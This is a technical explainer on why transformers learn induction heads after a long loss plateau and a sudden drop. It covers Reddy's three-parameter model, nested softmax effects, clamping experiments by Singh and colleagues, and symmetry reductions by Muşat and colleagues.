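The classifier still has thousands of weights, so Reddy replaced it with a single softmax layer. This layer learns a vector for each label and scores the label by the dot product of that vector with the content the query has collected. Reddy treats all labels alike, so each label's vector has dot product ζ with its own label token and ζ′ with any other. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two, ξ = ζ − ζ′, which is the readout strength.

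The formula follows the signal from the first layer to the output. It assumes B = 1, so exactly one item in the context matches the query. The label after that item has to attend to it, but other tokens compete for the label's attention. There is one competitor if the matching pair comes first in the sequence and 15 if it comes eighth. Reddy uses the average, which is N. The item's share of the label's attention is then e^(β₁)/(e^(β₁) + N), and the query gives the label a score of

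y = β e^(β₁)/(e^(β₁) + N)

In the second layer, the other 2N tokens are assumed to score 0. The correct label therefore gets a share e^y/(e^y + 2N) of the query's attention, and every other token gets 1/(e^y + 2N). Reddy leaves out the content that the query collects from the items, because it has no bearing on which label is correct and only adds noise. (The items still take up their share of the attention.)

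Finally, the classifier compares the labels. The correct label's score exceeds that of any other label in the sequence by z, and that of any label absent from the sequence by z′:

z = ξ (e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = ξ e^y/(e^y + 2N)

The first lead is smaller because the wrong labels in the sequence get some attention too. There are N − 1 of them, and L − N absent labels, so the cross-entropy loss is

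loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

When ξ = 0, the formula gives ln 32, the loss from guessing among all the labels. When β = 0, z is zero and the formula reduces to the one for guessing among the labels in the sequence. When all three parameters are large, the loss approaches zero.

The formula also ignores the randomness of training on small batches, and it treats unrelated vectors as exactly at right angles, which is only roughly true in 63 dimensions. The assumption that all other tokens score 0 is least accurate at the start of training. At that point the first layer averages over all tokens so far, so every token after the matching item has some of that item in its buffer, and the correct label stands out less than the formula predicts.

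### Why the parameters have to wait for each other

When all three parameters are zero, gradient descent can change only ξ, because the loss has no slope for the other two. The slope for ξ is (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or 0.044 with eight pairs and 32 labels. For small values of the parameters, the other slopes are roughly

slope for β ≈ 0.006 ξ

slope for β₁ ≈ 0.005 ξβ

(These are downhill slopes, so a positive number means that training increases the parameter.)

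Matching the query to the right label has no effect on the loss until the classifier begins to use what the query has collected. Previous-token attention, in turn, has no effect until the query compares itself with the buffers. So the readout (ξ) has to grow first, then matching (β), and then previous-token attention (β₁).

The following table shows how the slopes change as ξ grows while β and β₁ remain at zero:

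| ξ | Loss | Slope for ξ | Slope for β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.47 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.42 | 0.043 | 0.006 |
| 17 | 2.82 | 0.031 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 2.23 | 0.008 | 0.29 |

As the network gets better at guessing among the labels in the sequence, further improvements to the readout lower the loss less, while improvements to matching lower it much more. By ξ = 50, the slope for β is about 36 times the slope for ξ.

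Matching can begin before the first layer has learned anything, because evenly spread attention still puts a little of the right item into the label's buffer. In the formula, the right item makes up one ninth of the buffer at the start, which is enough for β to begin growing. Once β is above zero, β₁ can grow too. A larger β₁ puts more of the right item into the buffer, which makes matching more effective. Stronger matching increases the benefit of filling the buffer correctly, so the two processes then speed each other up.

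Reddy ran gradient descent on the formula, starting the parameters at zero, and got both the slow phase and the sudden drop. Suppose that N = 8, L = 32, and each parameter changes at a rate equal to its slope. The loss takes about 90 units of time to fall from 3.47 to 3.2, by which point ξ is about 4, β about 1.5 and β₁ about 1. It then falls below 1 in less than 10 more units. The loss falls faster because the slopes have become much larger, while the rule for changing the parameters stays the same.

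The effect of a parameter can also depend enormously on the others. Suppose β has already reached 6 and ξ has reached 10, and β₁ then rises from 0 to 5:

| β₁ | Label's attention to the item before it | Factor multiplying ξ in z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.05 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.17 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 72% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.002 |

Most of the improvement comes as β₁ rises from 0 to 2. If β is only 0.5, the same rise in β₁ from 0 to 5 raises the factor from 0.003 to 0.03 and lowers the loss from 3.03 to 2.75. If ξ is zero, the loss stays at 3.47 even if the first layer learns perfect previous-token attention.

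### Flat ground that ends in a cliff

Reddy describes a loss landscape in which almost level ground ends in a cliff, and attributes the cliff to "nested logits". A logit here is a score that goes into a softmax. The logits are nested because the first layer's softmax output helps set the logit in the second layer, and the second layer's softmax output helps set the logits in the classifier.

When a token has little attention, raising its score has little effect on its softmax weight. If the weight is p, a small increase in the score raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. This factor is 0.055 for one of 17 equally weighted tokens, peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, and falls back to about 0.05 when p is 95%. So even with a single softmax, a steadily rising score makes the weight follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

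Because the softmaxes are nested, these responses multiply. A change in β₁ affects the loss by passing through the first softmax, multiplication by β, the second softmax, multiplication by ξ, and the third softmax. Early in training, most of these factors are small, so their product is tiny. They then grow together, and the product grows far faster than any one of them. After the drop, the slopes shrink again because the network already gives the right label nearly all the probability.

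The one-layer network of Nguyen and Reddy doesn't need previous-token attention, so it has a shorter chain of the same kind. Early in training, the slope for its matching strength β is proportional to w e^β, where w is how strongly the retrieved label affects the prediction. Matching again strengthens slowly while w is small, and the factor e^β makes it speed up as β grows. This explains how a network with one attention layer can also learn abruptly.

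It is less clear how much of the effect comes from softmax and how much from the multiplication. Muşat and colleagues studied a simplified network with no softmax at the output and squared error instead of cross-entropy, and its loss still drops suddenly. Singh and colleagues get a similar curve from a toy model that only multiplies three factors. So the dependence between the parts seems to be enough to produce a plateau and a sudden drop, and softmax makes the drop sharper.

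### Another explanation: weak gradients through softmax

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, attribute the sudden fall more to softmax itself. They trained transformers on two-by-two grids of images. The top-left and bottom-right images are handwritten digits, each a 1 or a 2, and the other two are items of clothing. If the digits match, the network has to identify the clothing at the top right, and otherwise the clothing at the bottom left. Training gives feedback only on the final answer, so the network has to learn on its own that the digits matter.

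The transformers first learned to recognise clothing and chose between the two items at random, which gives an accuracy of 40% to 55%. Most stayed at that level for a long time. Seven of the ten runs then jumped to about 89%, after an average of 207 passes through the training data, and the other three were still stuck after 300. A convolutional network, an older type of image model that doesn't use attention, needed about three passes in all ten runs, so the task alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

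To find the missing step in a stuck transformer, Hoffmann and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read information from its layers. The classifiers could identify the digits in the picture, but not which item of clothing the network was supposed to identify. The network had all the information it needed but didn't combine it because, as its attention maps showed, it attended very little to the digits.

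The gradients for the matrices that produce the query and key vectors in the first layer were also about 3 to 10 times smaller than for the matrix that produces the value vectors. Hoffmann and colleagues trace this to the weak response of softmax. The parts of the picture with the digits all had small, nearly equal attention weights, so changing their scores slightly barely changed the output. As a result, the network was slow to learn to attend to them.

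They tested this explanation by changing the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. A lower temperature exaggerates differences between scores. They also tried NormSoftmax, an existing method that sets the divisor based on how widely the scores vary, and they rescaled the gradients to be equally large for all three matrices.

| Change to training | Runs that jumped | Average pass at which they did |
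|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 8) | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Equal gradients for the three matrices | 10 of 10 | 119 |
| Temperature of 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 |

NormSoftmax also made training much less sensitive to the learning rate. Across nine learning-rate schedules, with four runs each, all 36 runs with NormSoftmax showed a jump, compared with only four for the unmodified transformer.

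In a harder version of the task, the digit and the clothing in each row swapped places at random. Equal gradients and the unmodified transformer both failed in all four runs, but NormSoftmax succeeded in three. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that rescaling fails because most of the gradient comes from the clothing, so making the gradient larger mainly helps the network recognise clothing, which it can already do. In another version, the network had to group the digit 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Neither a lower temperature nor NormSoftmax produced a jump in any run of that version.

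The gradients are small but not zero. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained the unmodified transformer for 3,000 passes on the original task, all four runs jumped under every learning-rate schedule they tried. NormSoftmax also improved in-context learning in a 12-layer transformer on the handwritten-character task of Chan and colleagues, so the effect isn't limited to picture puzzles.

Reddy and Hoffmann et al. cite each other's work as evidence of a similar mechanism. In both cases, the network learns a partial solution first, and the gradient that would improve its attention is weak, though for partly different reasons. Reddy's formula starts with no readout, so the gradient for matching is zero at first. Hoffmann et al.'s transformers could already recognise clothing during their plateau, so a poor readout can't explain it. They still had to learn to compare the digits and to use the result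 to choose where to attend, and neither step is of much use without the other.

The temperature experiments don't show which explanation is better, because both predict that a lower temperature shortens the plateau. Multiplying the scores in Reddy's formula by a constant would also make learning faster, since the slopes would be steeper and each change in a parameter would move the scores further. Softmax can't be the whole cause, because the linear-attention network of Gopalani and Hu had a plateau without it.

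### What the formula can and cannot establish

Reddy calls the formula a phenomenological model, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour with a few chosen quantities, without deriving them from the equations of the full network. It shows that three parameters that depend on each other are enough to produce a plateau and a sudden drop, without a change in the data, a lucky random step or a sudden rewiring of the network.

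The formula also predicts that the full network has a reliable route to the in-context solution when there are more labels than pairs in the sequence, but not when the numbers are equal. Reddy tested the full network with several combinations of the two numbers, using six seeds for each, and the results matched the prediction.

The formula can't show that the full network follows the same path, and in one respect the network clearly doesn't. When the formula starts from zero, its loss begins to fall sharply at a value of around 3, when the correct label has a probability of only 4% or 5%. In the full network, accuracy first climbs slowly towards 12.5%. The formula gets the shape of the curve right but ends the plateau too early, as does the reduced model with the full classifier. This is probably because the full network has to learn the copying and routing that are built into the simpler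 models.

Reddy also chose the three parameters by hand, and a different choice might have reproduced the curve equally well. Muşat and colleagues largely remove this objection for their simplified transformer, where the same three quantities emerge from gradient descent on the weight matrices.

Muşat and colleagues also prove that the readout emerges first, then matching, then previous-token attention, which is the order in Reddy's formula. The proof assumes that only these three quantities can change and that all of them start at zero, whereas real networks start from random weights. It also assumes that all item, label and position vectors are exactly at right angles to one another, and that the query always matches the last pair. In Reddy's full network, the measures of matching and previous-token attention rise together at the jump, so those curves don't show which of the two comes first.

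The order may also differ in language models. Many of them use the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, a technique called weight tying. Reddy points out that this could align the classifier with the labels from the start, so that ξ starts high and the slow phase is unnecessary. Matching would then have a gradient from the first step, but previous-token attention would still develop only after matching.

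## Which parts of the circuit hold up the rest?

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to test which parts of the induction head delay the learning of the others. From the first step of training, they fixed some of the network's internal values at what a finished induction head would produce, and let gradient descent learn the rest. If a part was delaying the others, supplying it should change how the loss falls.

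### Why progress measures aren't enough

A progress measure only records an ordinary training run, so it can show that two quantities rise together but not that one causes the other.

A researcher can save copies of the network throughout training, then give each copy perfect previous-token attention and measure the loss. This shows how well the other parts worked at each point, but not how they would have learned if the attention had been perfect from the start, because the gradients that trained them depended on the imperfect attention.

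### A product of factors

Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model. It has three vectors, a, b and c, which stand for three parts of a circuit, and it learns them only through their product:

loss = ½ Σ (a\*ᵢ b\*ⱼ c\*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The stars mark the target values, and the sum runs over every combination of entries. When all three vectors are trained, the loss stays on a plateau and then drops. With c fixed at its target, learning is faster but still has a plateau. With both b and c fixed, the plateau disappears and the loss falls exponentially.

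Two single numbers are enough to show why. Let the target product be 1, so that the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Under gradient descent in very small steps, the numbers change at these rates:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Each number's rate of change is proportional to the other number. If both start near zero, both barely change, even though the error is near its maximum.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived and solved equations of this form for networks whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. If a and b start out equal, their product u follows

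du/dt = 2u(1 − u), which gives u(t) = e^(2t) / (e^(2t) − 1 + 1/u₀)

where u₀ is the product at the start. With a = b = 0.01, u₀ is 0.0001. The product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. While it is small, it doubles about every 0.35 units, but going from 0.0001 to 0.0002 makes no visible difference to the loss.

If b is fixed at 1, the equation for a becomes da/dt = 1 − a, and a approaches its target along a smooth exponential. It moves fastest at the start, when it is furthest from the target, and the remaining gap shrinks by 63% in every unit of time.

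| Time | Loss with a and b both learning | Loss with b fixed at 1 throughout | Loss with b set to 1 only for the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.066 | 0.473 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 0.462 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| 4 | 0.297 | below 0.001 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.049 | below 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The clamped run shows that a is easy to learn once b is in place. The last column is a progress measure for a from the run that trains both numbers. It makes a seem hard to learn because it starts slowly and then speeds up. Singh and colleagues found the same in their three-vector model, where two different progress measures for a changed suddenly but clamping showed no sudden change.

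A third factor makes the plateau much longer because each number's rate of change is then proportional to the product of the other two. If all three numbers start at 0.01, that product is initially 0.0001, whereas with two factors the rate is initially proportional to 0.01. The product of all three takes about 98 units of time to reach 0.1 and then about 2 more to reach 0.9.

This suggests a way to interpret clamping experiments on a real network. If the loss still plateaus and then drops with part of the circuit clamped, the network is probably still learning at least two parts that depend on each other. If the loss falls smoothly from the start, it probably has only one part left to learn. This rule can fail, because a single softmax can also turn steady progress into an S-shaped curve.

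### The network and the clamps

The clamping experiments use Singh and colleagues' task of labelling handwritten characters. The task is two-way one-shot classification, meaning that each sequence offers two options and one example of each. The characters come from Omniglot, a dataset of about 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each. Most experiments use 50 characters, one drawing of each, and five labels, which gives 78,400 different training sequences. A pretrained image network turns each drawing into a vector.

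The trained transformer also handled 100 new characters and pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training, so it hadn't just memorised the sequences. For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues left only Head 3 on in the second layer, since it can learn the task by itself. They then clamped different combinations of the circuit's five computations: (1) previous-token attention, (2) copying that token into the buffer, (3) routing queries, keys and values from the right dimensions, (4) matching, and (5) copying the label to the output.

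To supply a perfect first layer, Singh and colleagues clamped activations, the values that the network calculates for each input. They decided against copying the layer's weights from a trained network because, when they tried it, the new network learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights. A second layer with a different start first has to find the dimensions that serve as the buffer.

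| Computations supplied | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Everything except previous-token attention | Plateau, then a similar drop |
| 1 and 2 | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 4, and routing of queries and keys | Copying | Smooth exponential |
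| 5 and routing of values | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 5, and routing of values | Matching | Closer to exponential |

Singh and colleagues found that perfect previous-token attention made little difference, even when they gave it to several first-layer heads, although researchers often use it as a progress measure for induction heads. When they gave it to all eight, learning became far slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. By contrast, fixing the attention removed the plateau in Gopalani and Hu's one-layer network, where the search is complete once the network attends to the right numbers. Previous-token attention is only the first step of an induction head's search.

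To supply the whole first layer, Singh and colleagues ran each sequence through the network twice. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the second layer first received "A A 0 B A", in which every token except the first and the query is replaced by the one before it. They recorded where the second layer attended, then made it use the same attention on the original sequence. The second layer never had to separate a token's own content from its buffer, which makes the task somewhat easier than with a real first layer. This may explain part of the reduction from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations. The jump remained even with this help, which strengthens the evidence that matching and copying depend on each other.

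In a simpler experiment, Singh and colleagues supplied the whole match by making the second-layer head put all its attention on the correct label. A real head is never this accurate, so they also tried weaker versions with the other heads switched on, such as 70% of the attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. As they weakened the match, the exponential became slower, and the plateau and jump returned when the head attended equally to both labels. Copying can therefore start improving well before matching is perfect. The network even learned smoothly when the head attended only to the wrong label, because it could copy both labels and then subtract the wrong one.

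To build copying into the network, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the output scores and ruled out the other three labels. The network then didn't have to learn which labels were possible answers, but it still had a short plateau.

### Three parts that wait for each other

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes mainly from the interaction of three subcircuits:

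- **Layer 1** attends to the previous token and copies it (computations 1 and 2).
- **Matching** finds the right buffer, including the routing of queries and keys (part of 3, and 4).
- **Copying** takes the label to the output, including the routing of values (part of 3, and 5).

Copying is easy to learn alone, but it contributes to the delay because matching is of little use without it. Most earlier explanations treated copying as easy and focused on layer 1 and matching.

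The experiments show that a jump remains when the model doesn't have to learn layer 1, and also when it doesn't have to learn copying. They don't test in the same way whether a jump remains when the model has to learn layer 1 and copying but not matching. Clamping the second layer to a perfect attention pattern supplies matching, but it also removes the need to learn layer 1.

Singh and colleagues also compared clamping with progress measures in this network. They took checkpoints from an ordinary training run, gave each one perfect attention in either the first or the second layer, and measured the loss. The results correctly showed that the network learned copying sooner than the rest of the circuit. But the loss dropped suddenly in both cases, so these measures would not have revealed that copying alone is learned smoothly.

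In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on 12,800 classes whose labels changed from sequence to sequence. It got stuck on a plateau and learned very slowly. They then trained a new network with its second layer and output layer fixed at weights from a network trained on consistent labels. With only the earlier parts left to learn, the new network quickly learned to use the context.

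The donor network had used the context earlier in training, so its second layer might have been left over from that stage. In a stricter test, the donor was trained only on sequences that contained the right label but whose examples didn't indicate which label was right. Its weights still helped, but only when taken from the middle of training, between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. The second layer can evidently develop for another purpose and still work in an induction head, until it becomes too specialised.

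Instead of clamping, Gibson and colleagues scaled down the gradients of the induction-head circuit in their Markov-chain networks, so that it learned more slowly but still had to learn everything. This changed how many different chains the training data had to contain before the network used the context rather than memorising. How fast a circuit forms can therefore affect which solution the network finds, as well as when it finds one.

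### More classes slow matching, more labels slow copying

If the three subcircuits are separate causes of the delay, we should be able to slow one without slowing the others. Singh and colleagues did this by changing the data. Adding either classes or labels delayed the jump. They then supplied two subcircuits at a time to see how each change affected the third.

| Change to the data | Matching alone | Copying alone | Full network |
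|---|---|---|---|
| More classes | Slower | About the same | Later jump |
| More labels | About the same | Much slower | Later jump |

This makes sense because with more characters the network has to tell more of them apart, and with more labels it has to reproduce more of them accurately. When Singh and colleagues supplied only layer 1, so that the network had to learn matching and copying together, adding characters and adding labels both slowed learning, so looking only at the second-layer head as a whole would not have revealed the difference.

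The division into three subcircuits held for all five sets of random starting weights. The effect of the data was a little less consistent, because some ordinary runs learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. All these results come from one task with two examples per sequence and a network that trains in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this.

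### Is copying the same as readout strength?

The three subcircuits look much like the three parameters in Reddy's formula, which stand for previous-token attention (β₁), matching strength (β) and readout strength (ξ). Muşat and colleagues also arrived at three quantities in their simplified network. The lists cover the same functions, but they differ in how much of each function the network has to learn.

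| Job | Singh and colleagues | Reddy's formula | Muşat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the previous item in the label's buffer | Learn both attention and copying | Learn attention only | Learn attention only |
| Find the right buffer | Learn both routing and matching | Learn matching strength | Learn which contents to match, and how strongly |
| Turn the retrieved label into an answer | Learn value routing, copying and the output layer | Learn readout strength | Learn output strength |

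The formula agrees with the clamping results on most points. If β₁ is perfect from the start, the early slope for β is nine times as large but still proportional to ξ, so a plateau remains. If the match is perfect, only ξ is left to learn, and the loss falls fastest at the beginning. If ξ is already high, only previous-token attention is delayed, which should shorten the plateau.

The formula has the copying into the buffer built in, so setting β₁ to its perfect value is most like clamping the whole first layer. This may be why perfect previous-token attention did so little in the experiments, where the network still had to learn how to do that copying and where to find the result.

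Copying and readout strength play the same role, but copying covers more. In a full transformer, the second layer's value matrix has to carry the label's content to the query, and the output layer then has to read it out. Singh and colleagues count both steps as copying, whereas Reddy's ξ measures only the second, and the formula assumes that the content arrives intact.

With a perfect match, the formula's loss is ln(1 + (L − 1)e^(−ξ)), where L is the number of labels. If ξ changes at a rate equal to the slope of the loss, bringing the loss down to 0.1 takes only about 11% longer with 15 labels than with 5. But Singh and colleagues found that extra labels made copying much harder. The formula probably underestimates the effect because it uses a single ξ for all labels, so progress on one counts as progress on all. A real output layer has to learn a separate vector for each label, and with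 15 labels each is the right answer in only one sequence out of 15.

In the simplified network of Muşat and colleagues, copying and readout are a single quantity. The network has no value matrices, and its labels are new random vectors in every sequence, which it must reproduce rather than choose from a fixed list. It therefore has no individual labels to learn, and one number sets how strongly the retrieved vector appears in the output.

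## What moves the network off the plateau?

The parts of the circuit depend on each other, which explains why the plateau is long but not how it ends. If each part were useless without the others, none would have a gradient, and training could never start building the circuit.

In the two-number model from the discussion of clamping, with loss ½(1 − ab)², a and b never change if both start at exactly zero, because the gradient there is zero. This is a saddle point, since the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs.

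A tiny displacement can be enough to leave a saddle point, depending on its direction. If both numbers start at 0.01, their product grows to 1, but if one starts at 0.01 and the other at −0.01, both shrink to zero.

Real networks start from random weights and train on random batches, so they never sit exactly on a saddle point. But random displacements should send different runs in different directions, yet all six of Reddy's runs with 32 labels formed an induction head. A small gradient that points the same way in every run would explain why the outcome was the same.

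### A slope for the readout

In Reddy's formula, that gradient belongs to the readout strength, ξ, the only parameter with a slope when all three are zero.

The general expression for this slope has two factors:

slope for ξ at the start = (L − N)/L × 1/(2N + 1)

The first factor is the probability that the network initially assigns to labels absent from the sequence, and the second is each label's share of the attention. With 32 labels and eight pairs, their product is the 0.044 given earlier.

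If there are only eight labels in total, none are absent and the slope is zero. Close to the starting point, the formula then reduces to

loss ≈ ln 8 − 0.0057 ξβ

This is a saddle point. The loss falls if ξ and the matching strength β have the same sign, but the formula gives the same result whether both are positive or both are negative.

Positive values lead to the induction head. With negative values, the query attends least to the label it should retrieve, and the classifier chooses the label the query has collected least of. This reversed circuit can give correct answers, but inefficiently. At best, the correct label gets no attention and every other token gets a sixteenth, so the correct label's lead over the wrong ones is only a sixteenth of the size of ξ. The slope for ξ is also about 16 times smaller than in the normal circuit, so the lead can grow up to 256 times more slowly.

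Reddy simulated this case from two points near the saddle. One run reached the in-context solution, and the other slowly approached a worse one. Even the successful run took much longer than it would with 32 labels. Near the saddle, ξ and β take about 120 units of time to double, whereas under the formula for 32 labels, the entire plateau and most of the drop take about 100.

### Training with only eight labels

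Reddy tested the idea on the reduced model with the full classifier. Each sequence had eight pairs, one for each of the eight labels, so guessing a label from the sequence was no more accurate than guessing any label at random.

Two of the six runs learned to use the context. The other four improved slowly and settled at a higher loss. This is roughly consistent with each run having an even chance of either outcome, but six runs are too few to estimate the odds.

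Reddy mislabels this experiment as a test of H1, the first of the three hypotheses about the slow phase, which Reddy had already ruled out for the reduced model. The experiment tests H3, the hypothesis that doesn't involve extra attention to labels.

The failed runs, with eight labels, started at a loss of 2.08, the loss from guessing evenly. A network with 32 labels starts at a higher loss and can only approach 2.08 by learning to guess among the labels in the sequence. The runs with eight labels therefore start without the readout that the other runs develop as their loss falls. The task is also no harder with fewer labels, and in the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, fewer labels made copying easier.

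The experiment still changes the data rather than the readout. A more direct test would keep eight labels but give the network a working readout from the start. The formula predicts that every run would then succeed, because a positive ξ gives β a positive slope.

Reddy checked the full network and found that the same condition on the number of labels applies when the network also has to learn the copying and routing.

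Reddy calls the slow phase an "intrinsic curriculum". In machine learning, a curriculum is a training schedule that starts with easy tasks and moves to harder ones. Garg and colleagues, whom Reddy cites, used one to train transformers on difficult in-context tasks. In Reddy's task, nobody orders the examples by difficulty. The network learns the easy part first because, at the start, the loss has a slope only for that part.

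### Nineteen numbers instead of thousands

Muşat and colleagues started from a simplified transformer with full weight matrices and worked out which changes gradient descent can make to those matrices, whereas Reddy chose the parameters by hand.

Their items and labels are random vectors, new in every sequence. Each item also has a random position vector, and its label has the same position vector with the two halves swapped. The network can learn to use this relationship to link each label to the item before it. It has to reproduce the correct label's vector. If each item, label and position vector has 32 entries, the network has 28,672 weights.

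The limit of 19 independent quantities does not depend on how long the vectors are. It holds when each training step uses the average gradient over all possible data.

The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose we rotate every item and label in the same way. Random vectors have no preferred direction, so the rotated data are as likely as the original data, and the average gradient must stay the same. But rotating the data also rotates the gradient. The part of the gradient that compares items with items must therefore be a matrix that no rotation or reflection can change.

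Only multiples of the identity matrix have this property. Reversing the sign of one coordinate reverses the sign of every off-diagonal entry in its row and column. Since the matrix has to stay the same, those entries must be zero. Swapping two coordinates swaps their diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. Their shared value sets how strongly the network responds to a match.

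By the same reasoning, every block of weights that compares content with position must be zero, because we can reverse the sign of one without changing the other. Blocks that compare positions are described by two numbers, one for the same position vector and one for the vector with its halves swapped. This leaves three numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and four in the output layer. Weights that start at zero fit this pattern, and every gradient step preserves it.

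Muşat and colleagues also trained the network with ordinary random batches. The final weights had the predicted structure, with only the three numbers that make up the induction head growing large.

### Why the readout comes first

Muşat and colleagues prove that the readout emerges first when only those three numbers can change and every vector has a length of one. Their equations also show what causes this order.

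With untrained attention, the second layer returns the average of all the items and labels in the sequence. The correct label is part of this average, so reproducing the average is slightly better than producing zero. At best, this lowers the squared error from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), or about 0.94 with eight pairs. This is the squared-error counterpart of guessing among the labels in the sequence, and it gives the readout a slope of 1/N at the start.

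Once the readout has grown, matching has a slope too, because the untrained first layer already puts a little of the matching item into the correct label's buffer, as in Reddy's formula. The correct label gets about 1/(2N) of the query's attention, and the matching item makes up about 1/(2N) of that label's buffer. The slope for matching is proportional to the product of these two shares, and therefore to 1/N².

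Previous-token attention comes last because it grows at slightly less than β times the rate of matching, so it grows more slowly as long as β is below 1.

Muşat and colleagues say that a parameter has emerged when it passes one half. They prove that, for long sequences, the time this takes is proportional to N for the readout and to N² for matching and previous-token attention. Their equations become simple enough to solve approximately when N is large. With 100 pairs and a learning rate of 1, the results are:

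| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Readout passes one half | 70 |
| Matching passes one half | 10,000 |
| Previous-token attention passes one half | 17,000 |
| Loss collapses | 25,000 |

The loss stays close to 0.995 until shortly before it collapses. The readout accounts for less than 1% of this wait. For the rest, the gradient already points towards the full solution but is very weak. Doubling the number of pairs makes the whole wait about four times as long.

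Muşat and colleagues measured these times for different values of N, again with only the three numbers free to change, and found that they grew quadratically with N, as predicted. For matching and previous-token attention, they used a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.5 because it shows the gap between the two more clearly.

### Does the circuit need outside help?

Muşat and colleagues conclude that the induction head emerges without any contribution from the other 16 numbers. This seems to contradict Reddy, who says the network may need a curriculum to learn it.

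The disagreement is mostly about what counts as part of the circuit. Reddy describes guessing among labels as a separate strategy that the network learns first. The readout is what remains of that strategy afterwards, and Muşat and colleagues count it as one of the circuit's three parts. When they froze the other 16 numbers, the readout could still learn from the average of the sequence, so their experiment did not remove the curriculum.

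They could not easily have removed it the way Reddy did, by setting L equal to N. Their label vectors are new in every sequence, so there is no fixed list of labels for a sequence to use up, and the average of the sequence always contains some useful information.

The experiments also show that Reddy's simplified network can do without extra attention to labels, and Muşat and colleagues' without the 16 other numbers. In both cases, the circuit needs only a readout with the right sign from the slow phase, and any other source of such a readout should work as well.

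### Two weak patterns in Markov chains

Edelman and colleagues found that a network can also form an induction head when the simple strategy gives no benefit. They used Markov chains whose symbols are all equally common in the long run. This setup resembles Reddy's case of eight labels and eight pairs, where most runs failed.

Gibson and colleagues found two other sources of a consistent gradient in this kind of data. They used chains with ten states and random transition probabilities. For the theory, every sequence came from a new chain, so the network could not memorise the chains. They then simplified the transformer with a symmetry argument, as Muşat and colleagues did. The ten states are statistically interchangeable, so each matrix that compares states reduces to a single number.

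The simplified network predicts the next state by averaging four predictions:

| Weight | Source of the prediction | Prediction before the attention layers learn |
|---|---|---|
| w_A | The last state | The last state repeats |
| w_B | The first layer's output | Each state's frequency so far |
| w_C | The second layer's attention to the states themselves | Each state's frequency so far |
| w_D | The second layer's attention to the first layer's outputs | Approximately each state's frequency so far |

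Repeating the last state is usually a poor prediction, so training quickly reduces w_A to zero. The other three weights are then each about one third, and the network is on the plateau where it only counts how often each state has occurred. For the network to form an induction head, w_C has to approach 1 while previous-token attention (β₁) and matching (β) both become strong.

A rough calculation suggests that the plateau is a saddle point. If we replace every sum over the sequence with its long-run average, the loss depends on β and β₁ only through their product. The network could then move towards both positive or both negative values. But in five runs of the simplified network with different random seeds, the loss always dropped to the level of the induction head.

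A more careful calculation finds that each number also has a small slope of its own.

#### A push towards previous-token attention

In a random chain, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to match the state before the current one. After A, B, for example, the next state is A slightly more often than A occurs overall.

To see why, consider how a ten-state chain can leave A and be back there two steps later. It can go through any of the nine other states, and each of these routes has an average probability of 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100. It can also stay at A twice. That route uses the same transition probability both times, and the average of its square is 2/110, which is more than 1/100. (The square of an uneven quantity is larger on average than the square of its average.) Together, the ten routes have a probability of about 10.8%, compared with an average frequency of 10%. Summed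 over all ten states, the excess is

F₁ = 9/110 ≈ 0.08

If the last token attends a little more to the one before it, the first layer's output contains a little more of A, and the w_B prediction improves. The slope for β₁ is therefore w_B F₁/S, where S is the sequence length.

This push moves the network toward the induction head because previous-token attention is also that circuit's first step. The small gain behind the push comes from an unrelated shortcut, the w_B prediction, which the finished circuit doesn't use.

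#### A push towards matching

The push towards matching comes from the same kind of weak signal as in the labelling tasks. If B often follows A, the first layer's output at each B contains slightly more of A than usual, even when the layer attends evenly to everything so far, because an A has often just occurred. So when the sequence ends in A, matching on A directs slightly more attention to the Bs, which are good predictions.

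At position i, one extra A makes a difference of only about 1/i to the average. Added up over the sequence, these differences give H_S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/S, which is about ln S + 0.58. The slope for β is approximately

w_C I H_S/S

where I measures how much the next state depends on the current one. Gibson and colleagues prove that I is never negative. It is zero only if the current state gives no information about the next one, in which case there is nothing for an induction head to learn.

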